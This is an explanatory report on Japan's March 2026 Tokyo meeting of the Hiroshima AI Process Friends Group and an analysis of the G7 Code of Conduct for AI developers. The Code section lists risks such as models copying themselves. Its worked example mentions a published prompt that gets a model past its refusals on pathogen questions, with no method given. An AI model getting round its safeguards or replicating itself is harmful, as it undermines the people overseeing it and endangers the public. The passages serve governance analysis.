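# Japan's March 2026 ministerial meeting on AI use and the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group

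## The announcement and the groups behind it

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced on 19 February 2026 that the country would host a ministerial-level meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. The group consists of the countries and regions that voluntarily support a set of AI rules that the G7 drew up in 2023. The meeting took place in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026 and ended with the Action Plan 2026, a list of voluntary projects for the following year.

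Takaichi spoke by video to the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, the fourth in a series of international AI conferences that Britain began in 2023. Her speech, *AI Impact Summit Video Message by Sanae Takaichi, Prime Minister of Japan* (2026), included two sentences on the Tokyo meeting. Most of the rest was about trust. She said Japan wanted a "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" ecosystem, and that 60 "countries and region" already backed that idea as the Friends Group. A leading Indian AI company, which she did not name, had just joined the group's partners, she said. She also said Japan wished to host an AI summit. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs added in its summary, *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), that Japan would expand the Friends Group, including in the Global South (the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

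The Japanese news agency Jiji Press reported the announcement the same day in *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March*, which described a ministerial meeting on the "utilization" of AI. Takaichi had not used that word, and she had given the meeting no subject beyond building on the results in Delhi. The headline suggested a conference on how to put AI to work, although the participants had in common their support for a set of rules. *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025), a briefing paper of 2 December from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), described the planned event as a discussion of AI governance, meaning the rules, oversight and internal practices by which people manage the risks of AI. MIC's later *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) listed AI governance as one of two themes. The other, which matched Jiji's "utilization",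 was "social deployment", the government's term for putting AI to use in the economy and public services.

By February, the meeting's dates had been public for four months. MIC had announced them on 29 October 2025 in its *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), and by December it expected a mix of ministers and senior officials. Some participants were more senior than those at the group's first in-person meeting in February 2025. That meeting was attended by senior officials at director-general level from about 40 countries and regions, according to *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025), a notice from NICT, a Japanese state research institute. In March 2026, nine countries took part at ministerial level.

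### The G7, the OECD and the Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 is an informal group of rich democracies: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The group grew out of a summit that France convened in 1975, and it has no founding treaty and no power to make law. Its members take turns chairing it for a year, and the chair has much influence over what the group discusses. Japan chaired it in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT introduced the general public to generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like).

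At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to work out a common approach to AI. This work, called the Hiroshima AI Process, produced two main texts before the end of the year: the Guiding Principles for everyone involved with AI, and the Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Both are voluntary. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents them as the main parts of a "Comprehensive Policy Framework". Takaichi told the Delhi audience that the Process had developed the first international norms for generative AI. The claim has to be limited to generative AI because the OECD had adopted principles for AI in general four years earlier.

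The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a much more formal body than the G7. Its members founded it by treaty in 1961, and its permanent staff in Paris collect data, compare national policies and draft standards. Japan joined in 1964, the first Asian country to do so, as then prime minister Fumio Kishida recalled in a speech to the organisation reproduced in the Government of Japan's *Co-creation of the Flow of Change* (2024). The OECD's five value-based AI Principles date from 2019. Its members updated them in May 2024, the same month Kishida launched the Friends Group, as reported in JURIST's *Japan PM unveils international framework for generative AI governance* (2024).

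The G7 provides political backing but has no staff for follow-up, so the OECD runs the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow the Code of Conduct. The OECD also co-hosted the Tokyo meeting with the World Bank. Japan started the Friends Group, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and MIC announces its members and hosts its meetings.

### What a government takes on when it joins

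Kishida launched the Friends Group on 2 May 2024 at an event alongside the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in Paris, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joined online. In *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, Kishida (2024) called the group "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process". He argued that AI affects everyone, so many countries beyond the G7 should share an understanding of how to develop and use it. He announced 49 participating countries and regions but, as Newsday noted, named none of them. Some members announced their own participation, including Australia, whose Department of Industry, Science and Resources welcomed the group in *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* as a way to bring more Indo-Pacific voices into the discussion.

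The official definition of the group still consists only of Kishida's phrase about the "spirit" of the Process, and it sets no other condition for joining. Members can expect regular exchanges of information about AI policy and industry, some explanation of how the G7's texts work, and contact with companies and academics. MIC's descriptions of the group don't mention a fee, a law that members must pass or a report that they must file. The group's Action Plan 2026 likewise describes members as taking on their projects "on a voluntary basis" (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026).

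Another reason membership requires so little of a government is that the Code of Conduct is addressed to the organisations that build AI systems, and a government cannot follow it on their behalf. It can, however, encourage firms in its own country to follow the Code and to say publicly how they do so. One of MIC's stated purposes for the first in-person meeting was to get more developers in member countries to report through the OECD and so give the Code some practical effect. Its other purposes were to extend cooperation beyond the G7 and to teach officials from developing countries about AI policy.

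The Friends Group had 59 members in December 2025. By MIC's count that month, 16 countries, including Japan, and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it takes effect only after five ratifications. Some of the difference in numbers reflects who helped draft the convention, but most of it is probably because endorsing the spirit of the Hiroshima Process is easier than accepting a legal duty.

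The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group that trains AI policy specialists, thinks the Process gives up too much for this breadth, even though it has joined as a partner. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* reproduces a June 2025 statement to the G7 in which its president, Merve Hickok, and its founder, Marc Rotenberg, called the first company reports a meaningful step towards accountability. They also argued that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". Their first recommendation was that G7 countries ratify the Council of Europe convention. A country can take both approaches, as Japan has by signing the convention. It is unclear whether governments treat the voluntary group as a first step towards law or as a substitute for it, and membership alone does not show which.

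### The Partners' Community

Companies and other organisations cannot join the Friends Group, so Japan created a second body for them, the Partners' Community. MIC announced it on 28 February 2025, the closing day of the first in-person meeting. MIC's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* lists 16 founding partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, several large Japanese technology and telecoms firms, the OECD, the World Bank, Japan's aid agency JICA and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management.

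Private AI companies, public bodies and international organisations that support the spirit of the Process can take part as partners. Partners attend the group's meetings and give member governments information. Their stated purpose is to help those governments understand and apply the Process, and to bring more AI developers into the Reporting Framework. MIC states that partners take on no obligations, financial or otherwise, but it is not explicit about the terms for governments. A company can therefore be a partner without having reported on its own conduct. In November 2025, Adobe and Oracle's Japanese subsidiary were partners, but neither had a published report.

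The community more than doubled in a year, from 16 partners to 38 by the Tokyo meeting. It had 26 in October 2025, when the newcomers included Anthropic and the World Economic Forum, and 30 in November. One of those 30 was a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory School, which suggests that membership is open to a wide range of organizations. MIC's *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026) put the total at 36 on 16 February 2026. The only Indian organization among the new partners was Infosys, an IT services company, which was almost certainly the firm that Takaichi welcomed three days later.

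### From 49 members to 66

The Friends Group grew more slowly, by 17 members in a little under two years. The table combines the dates MIC recorded for new members in its *News & Updates* with information from its later press releases and briefing papers. The totals from 50 to 55 come from adding the new members to earlier totals. They are consistent with MIC's October 2025 count of "57 countries and one region" (the European Union), or 58 members.

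| Date | Members | New since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2024 | 49 | Founding members |
| 14 May 2024 | 50 | Kenya |
| 30 May 2024 | 52 | Brunei, Nigeria |
| 9 June 2024 | 53 | Israel |
| 6 September 2024 | 54 | Cambodia |
| 2 December 2024 | 55 | Viet Nam |
| 29 October 2025 | 58 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt |
| November 2025 | 59 | Switzerland |
| 16 February 2026 | 62 | Philippines, Senegal, Peru |
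| 16 March 2026 | 66 | Four more, probably including Kazakhstan |

Some of these dates are uncertain. For example, Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications says the country joined in May 2024, four months before MIC recorded its entry.

The figure of 60 that Takaichi gave on 19 February 2026 does not appear in the table. MIC had counted 62 on 16 February, and nobody seems to have explained the difference in public. She probably rounded. An out-of-date draft is a less likely explanation, because her text included the new Indian partner, which MIC had reported in the same paper as the 62. The better exact figure for that week is 62.

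Four more members joined within a month. Kazakhstan appears to be one of them, because it is on none of MIC's lists up to February, and Rinat Safin reported in *Japan noted Kazakhstan’s strong potential in the field of AI* that Japan's communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, had welcomed the country's participation. The March figures of 66 members and 38 partners appear to be the latest published. CAIDP repeated them on a page it updated in May 2026 or later, while the lists on MIC's English membership page, *Supporters*, are dated May 2025.

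Of the 13 members that joined between the launch and February 2026, only Israel and Switzerland belong to the OECD. The 49 founding members already included every other OECD country and every European Union member state, so the group had few rich democracies left to recruit and grew mainly in Southeast Asia and Africa. By February 2026 it included every country in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, except Myanmar and Timor-Leste. Its only African members were Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal.

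### The United States, India, China and Brazil

The United States and India are both on the full membership list of October 2025 and on a map of members that MIC published that December. Since neither is among the countries that joined later, both must have been members from the start. The United States joined under President Biden and was still listed well into President Trump's second term. This may be little evidence of American enthusiasm, because membership imposes no obligations and so gives a government little reason to leave.

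China is not on the October 2025 list or among the four countries that MIC had added by 16 February 2026. It is very unlikely to have been one of the last four to join, because it would have been the group's most important recruit and MIC would hardly have left it out of its account of the Tokyo meeting. China does take part in AI diplomacy elsewhere. In July 2024 it co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with the G7 nations and Brazil.

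Brazil is not a member of the Friends Group either, but it attended the Tokyo meeting as the only observer country. That same week, Japan's foreign ministry brought AI officials from seven countries to Japan on a study visit. Brazil was the only non-member among them, and Japan seems to want it to join.

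## The Tokyo meeting of 15 and 16 March 2026

About half of the Friends Group's members attended the Tokyo meeting, held on a Sunday and a Monday at the Hotel New Otani. The programme consisted mostly of speeches, roundtables and small-group discussions.

### Speeches and roundtables on the first day

Takaichi did not attend. Noriko Horiuchi, a state minister at MIC (the political post just below minister), read a message from her at the opening ceremony. In the message, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, Takaichi (2026) told participants that she had made AI a cornerstone of Japan's growth strategy since taking office in October 2025. She traced Japan's part in AI diplomacy back to 2016, when, as communications minister, she proposed at a G7 meeting that governments discuss the social and economic effects of AI. She mainly offered other countries help with development: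 AI that reflects their languages and cultures, training, joint research, and AI products for their social problems. She also wanted AI to be safe and spoke of minimising its risks, "including those related to information security". She did not mention the Code of Conduct or the Reporting Framework by name, or make any new commitment to either.

Yoshimasa Hayashi, the communications minister and the meeting's senior host, then called for collaboration, implementation and action. Two ministers from other countries gave keynote speeches: Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, and Chea Vandeth, Cambodia's minister of post and telecommunications. Chea described Cambodia's experience with AI and stressed transparency, fairness and putting people first, according to his ministry's *Minister Chea Vandeth Leads the Ministry Delegation to the 2nd Meeting* (2026).

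Both ministers held separate talks with Hayashi. Chea discussed a memorandum on cooperation that the two countries had signed in January. Gobind's talks covered the "data gap", agile governance (rules that governments revise often as technology changes) and the "leapfrog" advantage, according to *News From Mission* from the Embassy of Malaysia in Tokyo. "Leapfrog" presumably means that a country with little old infrastructure can go straight to newer technology.

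Presenters on the first day also included Yutaka Matsuo, an AI professor at the University of Tokyo who had also given the keynote at the first meeting, and Takuo Imagawa, a senior MIC official. Of the two co-hosts, the OECD announced that it was starting a pilot of a revised Reporting Framework, and the World Bank announced that it was setting up an AI Academy to train people in developing countries.

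Governments, companies and other organisations discussed AI governance and its deployment in society at the multi-stakeholder roundtables. One of the moderators was Yuko Harayama, who heads the Tokyo expert centre of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative linked to the OECD. Eight organisations ran exhibition stands, including Google, Microsoft, NEC, Salesforce and the South Korean school that had joined as a partner the previous autumn. Hayashi spoke again at the evening reception, as did Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister of state for AI strategy.

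### The breakout sessions and the closing

Marte Ingul, a state secretary in Norway's digitalisation ministry, spoke on the second morning. In her speech, *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, Ingul (2026) credited Japan with "leadership and foresight" in gathering countries around responsible AI.

Participants then split into four rooms for about three hours. The OECD and the World Bank each supplied a moderator: Audrey Plonk, a deputy director of the OECD's science and technology directorate, and Christine Zhenwei Qiang, the World Bank's global director for digital foundations. The other two moderators were Arisa Ema, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, and Denise Wong of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and telecoms. The co-hosts had a larger role than in 2025, when they gave presentations but MIC did not list them as hosts.

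MIC does not appear to have published minutes of these sessions, so the best evidence of what participants discussed is indirect. Cambodia's ministry reported in general terms that they shared experiences, best practices, challenges and possible solutions. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026) adds that they discussed bringing more countries and companies from the Global South into the two groups.

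MIC gave more detail in its one-page summary of the Action Plan, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, which sorts the projects under the meeting's two themes and links them to the discussions. The topics under AI governance were:

- how to apply the OECD's AI Principles and the Reporting Framework in practice
- how governments and companies can share what they know about governance and transparency
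- interoperability, meaning how far work done for the Reporting Framework also counts under a country's own rules, or work done under one national framework counts under another.

The first topic under social deployment was examples of AI that had helped with social problems. The second was what countries need before they can use AI widely: skilled people, computing infrastructure, small AI models and applications in local languages.

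Most of the plan was probably settled before the meeting, as is normal in diplomacy, although MIC's official account presents it as based on the two days of discussion. MIC wrote the summary before the closing ceremony, because it describes the announcement of the plan as still to come. Yet the summary already matches each project with the organisations that would carry it out, more than 20 in all, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Large companies rarely agree to such projects within a few hours. The breakout sessions may still have changed details.

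Jun Mukoyama, a parliamentary vice-minister at MIC (a political post one step below Horiuchi's), announced the plan at the closing ceremony. Tomoaki Shimada, who held the same rank at the foreign ministry, gave the final remarks. The summary in *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA’s attendance at the closing ceremony* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) is close to Takaichi's opening message. Both present AI as a pillar of growth and cover public and private investment and AI ecosystems tailored to each country.

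### Who came

MIC counted 190 participants, including some academics. They represented 34 of the 66 members (including Japan), 32 of the 38 partners, and Brazil, which attended as an observer. Even with the academics counted, that is an average of fewer than three people for each government or organisation.

Turnout was 84% among partners and 52% among members, partly because many partners were close by. Of the 26 partners that MIC listed in October 2025, ten were Japanese organisations or the Japanese subsidiaries of foreign firms. Companies also had a commercial reason to come, since officials from more than 30 governments were in one hotel for two days.

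MIC's account of the meeting links to what it calls a list of participating countries, but the link leads to the general membership page, which does not show who attended. MIC did name the nine countries that took part at ministerial level: Japan, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Indonesia, Peru, Finland and Switzerland. The foreign ministry's study visit adds the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam, and Wong's role as a moderator adds Singapore, which brings the number of identified governments to 13 of the 34. Egypt probably attended too, because its communications ministry took on one of the Action Plan's projects.

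Japan was the only G7 country among the nine. The other six and the European Union therefore sent officials below ministerial level or nobody. There seems to be no public record of which of them attended or whom they sent. MIC specifically listed the G7 countries among the participants in its reports on the first meeting, but did not do so in 2026. This could mean that some of them were absent, but it may only be a difference in drafting.

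### Comparison with the first meeting

The first in-person meeting took place at the same hotel on 27 and 28 February 2025. Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, sent a video message, and participants visited the electronics company NEC and the research institute NICT. On the second day, governments presented their AI policies and 13 of the new partners spoke. According to NICT, Harayama said in her closing speech that the Friends Group differed from other international frameworks because it imposed no legal obligations.

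MIC's special negotiator, Iida, chaired that meeting, according to the ministry's *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025). Members sent directors-general, who typically run a large department within a ministry.

| | February 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the time | 55 | 66 |
| Members present, including Japan | About 40 | 34 |
| Share of members present | Nearly three-quarters | 52% |
| Foreign participants' rank | Senior officials | Eight countries at ministerial level, the others lower |
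| Main result | Partners' Community | Action Plan 2026 |

The highest-ranking attendee was more senior than at the first meeting, but fewer countries attended, even though the group had gained 11 members in between. Attendance fell more steeply among the older members. At least five of the 34 countries in Tokyo in 2026 had joined since the first meeting (Indonesia, Malaysia, Peru, the Philippines and Switzerland), so at most 29 of the original 55 attended, compared with about 40 a year earlier.

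New members also account for much of the rise in participants' rank. Four of the eight foreign countries with ministerial-level participation (Indonesia, Malaysia, Peru and Switzerland) had joined since February 2025. Four of the 11 newcomers took part at that level, compared with four of the 54 older foreign members. A government that has just joined may want to mark the occasion, and its interest may fade later. The next in-person meeting will be a better test of whether these countries keep sending senior people.

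### How far it was a ministerial meeting

Jiji Press called the event a "ministerial conference" in February. But MIC had expected a mix of ministers and senior officials, and its account of the outcome calls the event simply the second in-person meeting.

The phrase "ministerial level" appears to cover some representatives below cabinet rank. Norway seems to be counted among the nine because of Ingul, who later recalled in *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI* (2026) that she had led the Norwegian delegation. She was a state secretary, a political appointee who works under a minister and does not sit in the cabinet. MIC did not name the representatives of Laos, Indonesia, Peru, Finland or Switzerland, some of whom may also have been deputies. The only foreign cabinet ministers it named were Gobind and Chea.

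The Tokyo meeting also differed from most ministerial meetings in its result, which was a list of voluntary projects rather than a ministerial statement. When Hayashi met Southeast Asia's digital ministers in Viet Nam in January 2026, they adopted a joint statement on AI. The digital and AI ministers of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies, adopted a statement at their meeting in July. The Tokyo meeting is best described as a working meeting of officials, companies and experts that a few ministers attended.

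A crowded calendar may explain the low turnout of ministers. The G7's digital ministers had met in Canada in December, and the Delhi summit had taken place less than a month before the Tokyo meeting, so a minister who had just flown to India could reasonably send an official to Japan. But the calendar does not explain why fewer countries came than in 2025, since the first Tokyo meeting also followed an AI summit, in Paris, by less than three weeks. Short notice is an even weaker explanation, because MIC had published the dates more than four months ahead.

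Cost is a more plausible explanation. Long-haul travel for a two-day meeting with no binding decisions is easy to cut from a budget, especially for a small ministry. Members can also keep up more cheaply online. MIC's *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026), a chapter of its annual white paper on communications, describes regular online meetings and an in-person one about once a year. The first meeting also had the appeal of novelty.

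Sending an official does not necessarily show a lack of interest either. Japan sent Imagawa, an MIC official, to the APEC meeting that China hosted in Chengdu in July, according to MIC's *Results of APEC Digital AI Ministerial Meeting (TELMIN12)* (2026). Rank is also a poor guide to which governments do the work. Egypt, Singapore and Thailand were the only foreign governments with named roles in MIC's summary of the Action Plan, and none of them was among the nine.

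The less favourable explanation is that most of the governments that wrote the Hiroshima rules no longer give them much political attention. A meeting about how to spread the rules was an obvious place for their ministers to show support, but only Japan's did. In the other governments' defence, the Friends Group exists mainly to reach countries outside the G7, and their ministers already had a forum of their own. Still, the absence of ministers from all six suggests that the group now depends heavily on Japan.

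Japan's diplomacy helps explain who came. Four of the eight foreign countries represented at ministerial level belong to ASEAN. According to MIC's *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting with Japan* (2026), Hayashi had promoted the Tokyo meeting to ASEAN's digital ministers in January as part of a joint work plan, which they supported. All the officials on the foreign ministry's study visit except Brazil's came from ASEAN countries. After the meeting, the group visited start-ups, laboratories and a drone manufacturer.

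Some delegations had other business in Tokyo. Gobind visited Toshiba and NEC on 17 March. Chea's delegation visited Japan's space agency and met three Japanese firms, according to the Cambodian state news agency's *Cambodian Minister Explores Digital Cooperation with Japanese Firms* (AKP, 2026). Norway held a business roundtable on industrial AI at its embassy, and the Japanese side proposed a follow-up conference, which took place in Oslo in May. The trip was worthwhile for these countries even if the Hiroshima Process was a minor reason for it, so their ministers' presence is better evidence of good relations with Japan than of commitment to the Code of Conduct.

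### Press and expert coverage

The meeting received little independent coverage. Jiji reported the announcement in February, but most accounts of the meeting came from the Japanese government, the visiting ministries and partner organisations such as CAIDP. AKP's report was based on an official statement and focused on the Cambodian delegation's visits to companies.

One of the few outside analyses, *Understanding the Hiroshima AI Process* (Terakawa, 2026), appeared on the website of the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Takaya Terakawa, who runs a firm called Technica Zen, saw the meeting as a shift from setting principles to putting them into practice. That fairly describes the Action Plan's purpose, but a list of planned projects cannot show that the shift has happened. His figures for "participation from 66 countries and 38 organizations" are the memberships of the two groups,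 not attendance in Tokyo.

Ayako Takemi, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo who has advised the Japanese government, made a stronger case for the meeting in the summary of a conference talk, *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*. She argued that summit declarations rarely lead to lasting cooperation on a technology that people only partly understand, while repeated discussion gives governments and companies a shared vocabulary and comparable practices. She cited the Tokyo meeting as "deliberation at scale", with 190 participants from 35 countries and regions and three-hour breakout sessions.

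If she is right, the lack of G7 ministers matters less, because officials and experts do most of this work. But the number of participants and the length of the sessions show only that people had a chance to deliberate. Outsiders would need to know what people argued about in the four rooms to judge whether anyone learned something or changed a policy as a result, and neither MIC nor the participants seem to have published that.

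## The code of conduct that member countries support

The governments and companies in Tokyo had come to promote the Code of Conduct, which the G7 wrote between May and October 2023. It is eight pages long and lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. It is fairly specific about which risks developers should look for, but vague about what they should do after finding one.

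### How the G7 reached a text in 2023

After the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, OECD staff drafted a report in July and August on the G7 members' concerns about generative AI, including disinformation, copyright, privacy, fairness and security. The digital ministers met online on 7 September to discuss how to respond. In a statement that day, the G7 (2023) called a code for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and published ten draft principles as the basis for the code.

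The ministers also agreed that each jurisdiction could apply the principles through laws, voluntary commitments or a mix of both. They would probably not have agreed on a common text otherwise. The EU and Canada were working on laws covering AI in all industries, while Japan, Britain and the United States leaned towards rules for particular industries or for the most powerful models (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, 2025).

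The draft had 11 principles by 13 October, when the European Commission opened a one-week consultation on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*. The added principle covered training data, personal data and intellectual property, which the ministers had left open in September. Other changes between September and the final version made some principles stricter and others looser. Developers originally had only to "endeavor" to find vulnerabilities after release. The G7 dropped that word and added incidents and misuse to what developers had to look for. It also added "where technically feasible" to the principle on watermarks and "where appropriate" to the one on technical standards.

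On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed the principles and the Code and called on developers to commit to the Code (G7, 2023). Britain's AI Safety Summit opened two days later, and the leaders probably wanted to publish first. Japan's consultation on the draft principles closed on 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*, so comments from its last week came too late to affect the text the leaders had welcomed.

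Some of the Code's content was already familiar to the companies. Inflection AI, an American developer, endorsed it at once and wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the Code built on promises companies had made at the White House in July.

The ministers finished the work on 1 December. The G7 (2023) endorsed a set of principles for all AI actors, planned a website listing the organisations that had committed to the Code, and promised to propose ways to monitor those organisations. The monitoring plan led to the OECD's Reporting Framework.

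### How the principles differ from the Code

The October principles and the Code are both for developers and have almost identical headings. The Code mostly adds detail. On security, for example, the principles mention protecting model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief would need them to run a copy of the model. The Code adds limits on who can access the weights, regular security reviews and a programme for detecting insider threats.

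The Code is weaker in two places than the G7 principles it was meant to elaborate. The principles call for "appropriate transparency of training datasets", while the Code only lists transparency among the measures a developer could take. The principles also warn against developing systems in ways that "enable criminal misuse", where the Code says "promote". The Code's version is much easier to satisfy, because almost any capable model enables some crime but few developers promote it. The G7 doesn't appear to have explained either change, and both may be accidents of drafting.

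The G7's December text, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, extends the same 11 principles to organisations that deploy or use advanced AI, as far as each is relevant to them. It adds a twelfth principle on responsible use, under which people and organisations should improve their understanding of AI and share information about new risks. The ministers specified that users of open-source models are not exempt. The G7 wrote no code of conduct for deployers or users, so only the general principles apply to them.

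### The 11 actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks). Organisations should follow it in proportion to the risks. Companies, universities, charities and public bodies can endorse it.

**Testing and incidents (actions 1 and 2).** Developers should test their systems at several points before and after release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers should also keep records of their data, processes and decisions. The Code lists the risks that they should consider:

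- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- danger to health or safety, for example through control of physical systems or interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of laws such as those on privacy
- threats to democracy and human rights, including disinformation
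- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or community.

After release, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and fix what they find. The G7 encourages them to reward outsiders who report problems.

**Openness (actions 3 and 4).** Developers should publish a report on every significant new release, covering their safety evaluations, the system's limitations, its effects on society and the results of red-teaming. They should also tell other developers, governments and researchers about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards, while protecting intellectual property.

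Actions 5 and 6 cover internal management. A developer should adopt and publish policies for managing risk and train its staff to follow them. It should also protect its model weights, algorithms, servers and data against hackers and its own employees.

Under action 7, people should be able to recognise AI-generated content through watermarks or other technical marks. The marks should identify the service or model that produced the content but need not identify the user. Action 11 covers privacy, copyright and the quality of training data.

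Under actions 8, 9 and 10, developers should prioritize research on reducing risks, build systems that help in areas such as climate change, health and education, and contribute to international technical standards. These actions are the hardest to check because the G7 did not define how much spending or effort counts as prioritizing.

The code's language is stronger for some actions than for others. Organisations "commit" to investing in safety research and "should" publish transparency reports, but in action 11 the G7 only "encourages" them to manage data quality and respect copyright. The firmest sentence in that action restates their existing duty to comply with the law.

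### A worked example

Under the code, a company developing a general-purpose model that can answer questions, write software and produce images should store the weights securely, document its training data and test the model at several checkpoints before release. The company chooses the checkpoints, the outside testers, how long those testers have and how much of the system they can examine.

The testers find that the model is good at discovering flaws in software and gives some useful help with making a dangerous pathogen. Both abilities are on the Code's list of risks. The G7 recognised that cyber skills can also help defenders and might be appropriate to include, so the company can reasonably keep the model's ability to find software flaws. For the pathogen risk, it should take "appropriate" measures to keep the risk from being "unreasonable". It could train the model to refuse such questions,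 block them with a filter or postpone the release. It could also conclude that the model adds little to what is in textbooks, and release it unchanged. The Code contains no test for which of these responses is good enough.

At release, the company should publish its report, including the evaluations and red-teaming results. It has to decide how much detail is "meaningful" and whether a later upgrade is "significant" enough to need its own report. It might watermark images but argue that marking text reliably is not technically feasible.

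Three weeks later, a user publishes a prompt that gets the model to answer questions about pathogens that it would normally refuse. Under the code, the company should fix the problem, record it and share information about it with other developers and the authorities "as appropriate". The code sets no deadline, and none of its actions mentions withdrawing a model. The company might fix the problem within a day but tell nobody, arguing that the details would help attackers.

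The company could not honestly claim to follow the Code if it had done no testing, published nothing about the model or ignored reports of misuse. Beyond that minimum, it makes most of the choices itself.

### What the Code lacks

The Code has no risk thresholds, deadlines, supervisor or penalties. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI for the European Commission, which published it in 2025. Signing that code is also voluntary, but it describes a way to comply with the binding AI Act. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date when the Act's duties took effect for new models and 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

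The table compares the Hiroshima Code with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code on the most serious risks.

| | Hiroshima Code of Conduct | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with "the most advanced AI systems" | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 computing operations in training |
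| Unacceptable risk | No set method for judging it | Company sets and justifies criteria, including risk tiers, in a written framework |
| Outside testing | One part of a recommended mix | Expected, unless the model is similar to a safe one or no qualified tester is available |
| Serious incidents | No deadline | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Supervisor | None | The EU's AI Office |
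| Possible consequences | None | Demands for information, access to models, recalls |

The shortest deadline, two days, is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies have five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and 15 after serious harm to someone's health.

Even the EU code leaves companies to define their own risk tiers, but they must do so in writing, state what safeguards each tier would require and notify the AI Office of the framework. In the worked example, the company would have had to set its criteria for pathogen risks before the release, making it harder to choose a convenient answer after seeing the test results.

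A numerical threshold can cover more models than intended. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, many of them far less advanced than the leading ones. The G7's loose definition avoids that problem, but it lets a developer decide that its own system is not advanced enough to count.

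### The case for voluntary rules

One argument for the G7's choice of a voluntary code is speed. Agreement among many governments on binding duties takes much longer, and the G7 avoided most of that work by leaving the duties out. The Code took less than six months, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the final law appeared in July 2024. A single government can make binding rules faster. By Habuka and Socol de la Osa's account, China put rules for generative AI services into force in August 2023, before the G7 had finished its voluntary text.

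Speed is also less useful if nobody updates the text. The G7 called the Code a "living document" and promised to review it as necessary, but appears not to have revised it. CAIDP's list of official Hiroshima documents, which runs to December 2025, includes no new version.

A better argument is that the Code leaves room for different legal systems. The EU described it as a complement to its binding law in the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), while governments that preferred voluntary commitments could support the same text. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the Code with the G7 members' own policies and found a high degree of interoperability. This is encouraging for companies that work in several countries, but it is partly a result of the Code's design, because a text that allows for laws, voluntary commitments or both will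 fit almost any system. Schildkraut and Millar (2024), two lawyers at Arnold & Porter, drew attention to the different national approaches behind the agreement in *The Illusion of International Consensus*.

The third argument is wide membership. Callegari and Alaamer, in *Diverging paths to AI governance*, write that the Process gives countries without established AI institutions a flexible way to adopt shared principles before they pass laws. They work for the World Economic Forum, which belongs to the Partners' Community. Their argument is a good one for officials who need a starting point, but it is weaker for the safety of the most advanced models, because only a few companies build them. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that most of these companies are based in G7 countries, so a stricter agreement among the seven governments could have covered them without the Friends Group's other members.

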